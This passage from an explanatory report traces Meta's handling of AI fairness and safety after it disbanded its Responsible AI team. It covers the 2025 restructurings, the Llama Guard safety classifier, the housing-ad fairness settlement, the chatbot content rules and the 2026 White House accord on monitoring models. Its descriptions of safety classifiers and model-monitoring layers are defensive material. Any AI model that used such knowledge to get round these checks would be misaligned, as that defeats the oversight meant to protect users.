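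Frimpong's account of Meta does not discuss the November 2023 breakup, so it cannot show whether oversight weakened afterwards. His concept of ethics suppression requires a structure that still exists, so it fits RAI better before the breakup than after it. His recommendations are close to Kompella's. He would build oversight into development but also keep independent reviewers who can delay a release.

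### Questions of fact that divide the readings

The disagreement is partly about facts that Meta could establish from its own records. The table lists the answers expected under each reading.

| Question | Retreat | Reorganisation | Little change |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much time did former RAI members spend on reducing harm? | Much less after the move | As much or more after the move | Similar before and after |
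| How often did specialists' advice change a product? | Less often after the move | More often after the move | Rarely before or after |
| Could anyone outside a product team delay its launch over bias or safety? | Less easily after the move | Yes, if Meta followed Kompella's hybrid approach | No, before or after |
| Who checked feed ranking and advertising for bias? | Fewer people, or nobody, after the move | Product teams or another central group | Few people even before the move |

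The answers also depend on where the comparison starts. The breakup may have changed very little about the situation in October 2023, when RAI was already small and had little autonomy. But if the comparison starts at RAI's peak, the same facts could show a retreat that was mostly over by the time Meta disbanded the team.

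## What became of the people and the work

Some people from RAI went on to work on Meta's generative AI, and the company kept publishing safety tools for language models. But 18 months later, Meta also split up the group that had taken in most of the team. Work on algorithmic bias, the team's older subject, has been less publicly documented since 2023. The best-documented example is an advertising system that Meta built to settle a lawsuit.

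### Former members

Meta did not name the people it moved, so the author lists of its research papers are one of the few ways to trace them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, describes the language models Meta released that year. It lists hundreds of contributors, including Isabel Kloumann, the founding member of SAIL who presented Fairness Flow in 2018, and Esteban Arcaute, who had directed RAI.

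Their listing as contributors is weak evidence that either was still working to reduce harm, because the paper does not record what each contributor did and the list also includes Jon Carvill, the spokesman who had defended the breakup to reporters. Kloumann had also co-authored *Llama 2* (2023), by Touvron, Martin and colleagues, which came out four months before the breakup. Her work on generative AI therefore began before the breakup, and she may already have left RAI by then.

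Others pursued similar work outside Meta. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who left in 2021, later led OpenAI's Preparedness team. Miranda Bogen, a co-author of *Fairness On The Ground*, went on to direct the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit. These few careers are weak evidence of what happened to the rest of the team of about 25, since directors and published researchers are much easier to trace than other staff.

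### The end of the Generative AI group

Anyone from RAI who was still in the Generative AI group in 2025 went through at least two more reorganisations that year. In May, Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, split the group in two, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google*. An AI products team took over the Meta AI assistant and the AI features in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. A second team, AGI Foundations (short for artificial general intelligence), took over the Llama models. Meta cut no jobs in the split. Cox told staff that he wanted to give each team "more ownership" and make them less dependent on each other.

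The second unit lasted about three months. In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, and in August Wang closed AGI Foundations. Its two leaders moved to other projects. The new structure had four groups, for research, large models, product-focused research and infrastructure, according to The Decoder's *LeCun now reports to Alexandr Wang*. The Information counted this as Meta's fourth AI restructuring in six months, according to Capital Brief's *Meta splits AI division into four new groups in latest restructuring*.

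Wang told employees that the new structure would let Meta reach superintelligence "with more velocity over the long term" (Goldman, *Meta wants to speed its race to 'superintelligence'*, 2025). In October, Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division. Wang wrote that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision" (Bloomberg, *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster*, 2025).

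Those conversations matter to specialists who must rely on persuasion, like the ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed. The breakup of RAI exposed most of its members to the upheaval of 2025 but did not cause it. The upheaval followed delays and disappointing results with Meta's newest models. A central team might have avoided it, although Meta had already moved RAI once and cut its staff while it was central.

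### Purple Llama and Llama Guard

On 7 December 2023, 19 days after news of the breakup, Meta launched Purple Llama, a project that gives developers free tools for making generative AI safer. The name comes from computer security, where red teams attack a system, blue teams defend it, and purple teams do both. The first release contained a set of cybersecurity tests and Llama Guard, a language model that screens conversations between people and chatbots.

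Inan, Upasani and colleagues explained the method in *Llama Guard* (2023). When a user sends a message, Llama Guard receives the conversation, a list of forbidden categories such as criminal planning, and an instruction to judge the message. It generates "safe", or "unsafe" followed by codes for the categories the message falls under. If the message passes, the chatbot writes an answer, and Llama Guard runs again with an instruction to judge that answer. The second check can catch a dangerous answer to an innocent question. The developer decides what happens to anything that fails.

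Llama Guard is a small version of Llama 2 that Meta trained further on about 14,000 prompts and answers labelled by its own red team. Like any language model, it calculates a probability for each possible next word, so a developer can use the probability of "unsafe" as a score. A tutoring service for children might block everything above 20%, for example, while a service for crime writers might block only what scores above 80%. The lower threshold would block more harmless messages but miss fewer harmful ones. Developers can also rewrite the list of categories without retraining the model, although the model may be less accurate on categories unlike those in its training data.

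The launch is unlikely to have been the first result of moving RAI's staff, since 19 days is too short to train, test and document such a model. *Llama Guard* has 11 authors, five of whom had also worked on *Llama 2* before the breakup. None had written *Fairness On The Ground*. Former RAI members may have contributed to later versions, but Meta's generative AI staff were already building safety tools before the reorganisation.

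Llama Guard also does a different job from Fairness Flow. If a chatbot gave men fuller career advice than it gave women, every answer could still pass as safe. The problem would appear only when someone compared many answers to men with many answers to women, which a filter that checks one conversation at a time cannot do.

Meta looked for bias in its language models before the breakup. *Llama 2* reported how often different pronouns and demographic groups appeared in the training data, and tested whether the models wrote more positively about some groups than others. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* found that the model card for Llama 3.3, released in December 2024, covered cybersecurity, child safety and weapons risks but did not report on fairness or bias. The comparison is uneven because *Llama 2* is a long research paper and a model card is a short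 summary. The White House commitments study also credited Meta with red-teaming that covered societal risks, so the missing results do not show that Meta ran no tests.

When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, the bias it discussed was political. It wrote that leading language models had historically leaned left, and reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3. These refusal rates do not measure whether a model serves women as well as men. Accusations of political bias had also helped make bias a priority for RAI's predecessor in 2018.

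### Fairness in advertising and ranking

The system with the clearest record after the breakup deals with housing advertisements. In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that its advertising system discriminated in who was shown these advertisements, and the two sides settled. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, then the maximum under the Fair Housing Act, and agreed to stop giving housing advertisers targeting options related to characteristics the Act protects. It also agreed to change how it delivered the advertisements.

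The second change was necessary because an advertiser can choose a balanced audience and still reach an unbalanced one. Suppose half the people eligible to see an advertisement for a flat are women. If Facebook's software predicts that men are more likely to click, it may show the advertisement mostly to men. Meta built the Variance Reduction System to compare the people who see an advertisement with the people who could have seen it, and to adjust delivery when the two groups differ too much.

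The system has to estimate people's race and ethnicity, which it does using their surnames and where they live. Guidehouse, the consulting firm that checked Meta's compliance, noted that Meta had discussed its threshold for these estimates in a November 2021 white paper. Jonathan Tannen, who had described Fairness Flow with Kloumann earlier that year, co-wrote the paper. At least some of the thinking behind Meta's earlier fairness research therefore survived in a working product.

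The Justice Department and Meta agreed on targets in January 2023. By the end of that year, Meta had to keep the difference between the eligible and actual audiences to 10% or less for 91.7% of housing advertisements when measured by sex, and for 81% by estimated race or ethnicity. Guidehouse issued its first report in June 2023 and another on 30 October, less than three weeks before the breakup. Court oversight was to run until 27 June 2026, so Meta could not abandon the system when it disbanded RAI. The system is therefore good evidence that some fairness work continued, though not that Meta would have continued it by choice.

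Meeting the targets also did not guarantee fairer access to housing. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* found that the settlement's terms allowed a version of the system that did not meaningfully improve people's opportunities. One reason is that the settlement's targets are based on how many times an advertisement appears, not how many different people see it. In a hypothetical example, Facebook could show an advertisement for a flat 50 times to men and 50 times to women, but reach 50 different men and only ten different women. Five times as many men as women would then have had the chance to learn about the flat.

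The European Union's Digital Services Act, which began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, requires them to tell users the main factors behind their recommendations. This gave Meta a legal reason to keep explaining its feeds, which was the purpose of RAI's system cards. If Meta kept publishing such explanations, that would therefore not show that RAI's work had carried on as before. Outsiders would also find it difficult to judge whether a card is up to date, because they cannot compare it with the ranking system it describes.

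### Who could stop a launch

RAI never had the power to stop a launch, so its breakup did not remove a veto. In a separate process, reviewers assessed new features for risks to privacy and society, and product teams needed their approval before release. In May 2025 Allyn and Bond reported for NPR, in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision listing the risks and the requirements to meet before launch. Human review would no longer be routine, but a team could ask for it.

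Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for new and complex problems. But internal documents showed that it was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, the former head of the Responsible Innovation team, told NPR that most product managers and engineers were not privacy experts and that Meta did not mainly judge them on privacy. RAI's move into a product group raised a similar worry, though NPR did not link the automation plan to the breakup 18 months earlier.

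A second case concerned the rules for Meta's chatbots. In August 2025 Horwitz's Reuters article *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* described an internal document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what the chatbots were allowed to say. It permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children and, in some circumstances, statements that demeaned people because of characteristics such as race. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, called the passages about children erroneous and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

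This is the strongest evidence that Meta's checks on generative AI failed after the breakup. They failed even though the chief ethicist was among those who approved the rules. No one can know whether RAI would have done better. The team specialised in measuring bias, had little autonomy and might never have seen the document.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. If Meta judges that a model would significantly help someone cause one of a set of catastrophic outcomes, it promises not to release the model until it has reduced the risk. If the model would uniquely enable such an outcome and Meta cannot prevent it, Meta promises to stop development. A leadership team within the company decides whether to approve a release. The framework sets no comparable limit for bias, so a model that worked badly for one group of people could still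 meet its requirements.

In July 2023 Meta and six other AI companies made eight voluntary promises to the Biden administration, and nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* compares Meta with its competitors on 30 yes-or-no questions based on those promises. Two researchers independently scored every company using documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

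Meta passed 20 of the 30 tests, or 66.7%, compared with an average of 53% and a high of 83% for OpenAI. Meta failed the test on empowering trust and safety teams, which required a company to identify such a team and show that it had either adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Meta's safety tools for outside developers were not enough, because they do not show that anyone inside the company can overrule a product manager. But it would be a mistake to blame this failure on the breakup, since 14 of the 16 companies failed the same test, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and only Google and Inflection passed. A failure also meant only that the researchers had found too little published evidence, so Meta may have had an empowered team that it never described.

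### Virtue AI and the White House accord

In June 2026, Meta hired safety specialists from Virtue AI who had built tools that automatically attack AI systems to find weaknesses, and tools that block unsafe behaviour while the systems run. It let them go about three months later. According to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026), two of the founders, Bo Li and Dawn Song, were to report to Nat Friedman, who led Meta's AI products, and Sanmi Koyejo was to report to the head of its fundamental research lab. Meta had again placed safety specialists under product and research managers. An internal memo described keeping Meta's systems safe, reliable and trustworthy as "foundational".

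Gold reported on 2 October that Meta attributed the departures to clashing work styles, but Meta did not explain the clash. It could have been a dispute over how much safety work should slow down a product, or an ordinary failure to merge a small company into a large one. Either way, losing the specialists so soon is hard to reconcile with a steady plan for building that expertise.

Three days before that news, Zuckerberg and the leaders of five other companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea for the accord to a conversation involving Zuckerberg. As 전 noted, he had argued that developers should set their own pace rather than leave it to outside regulation. The accord calls for four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'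 Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Companies should monitor their models during training and use, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works and that staff fix any problems. An outside auditor should then assess the controls, and an independent board committee should receive reports from everyone involved.

Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that in December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the month. They also agreed to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and to aim for a first meeting of the board committee by then. A team that reports to independent directors could bypass product managers, which RAI could not do. Yet the accord creates no legal requirements, and the companies have set no deadline for the auditors' work. The risks it names include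 cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems, but not bias, so Meta could keep its promise in full without replacing most of what RAI did.
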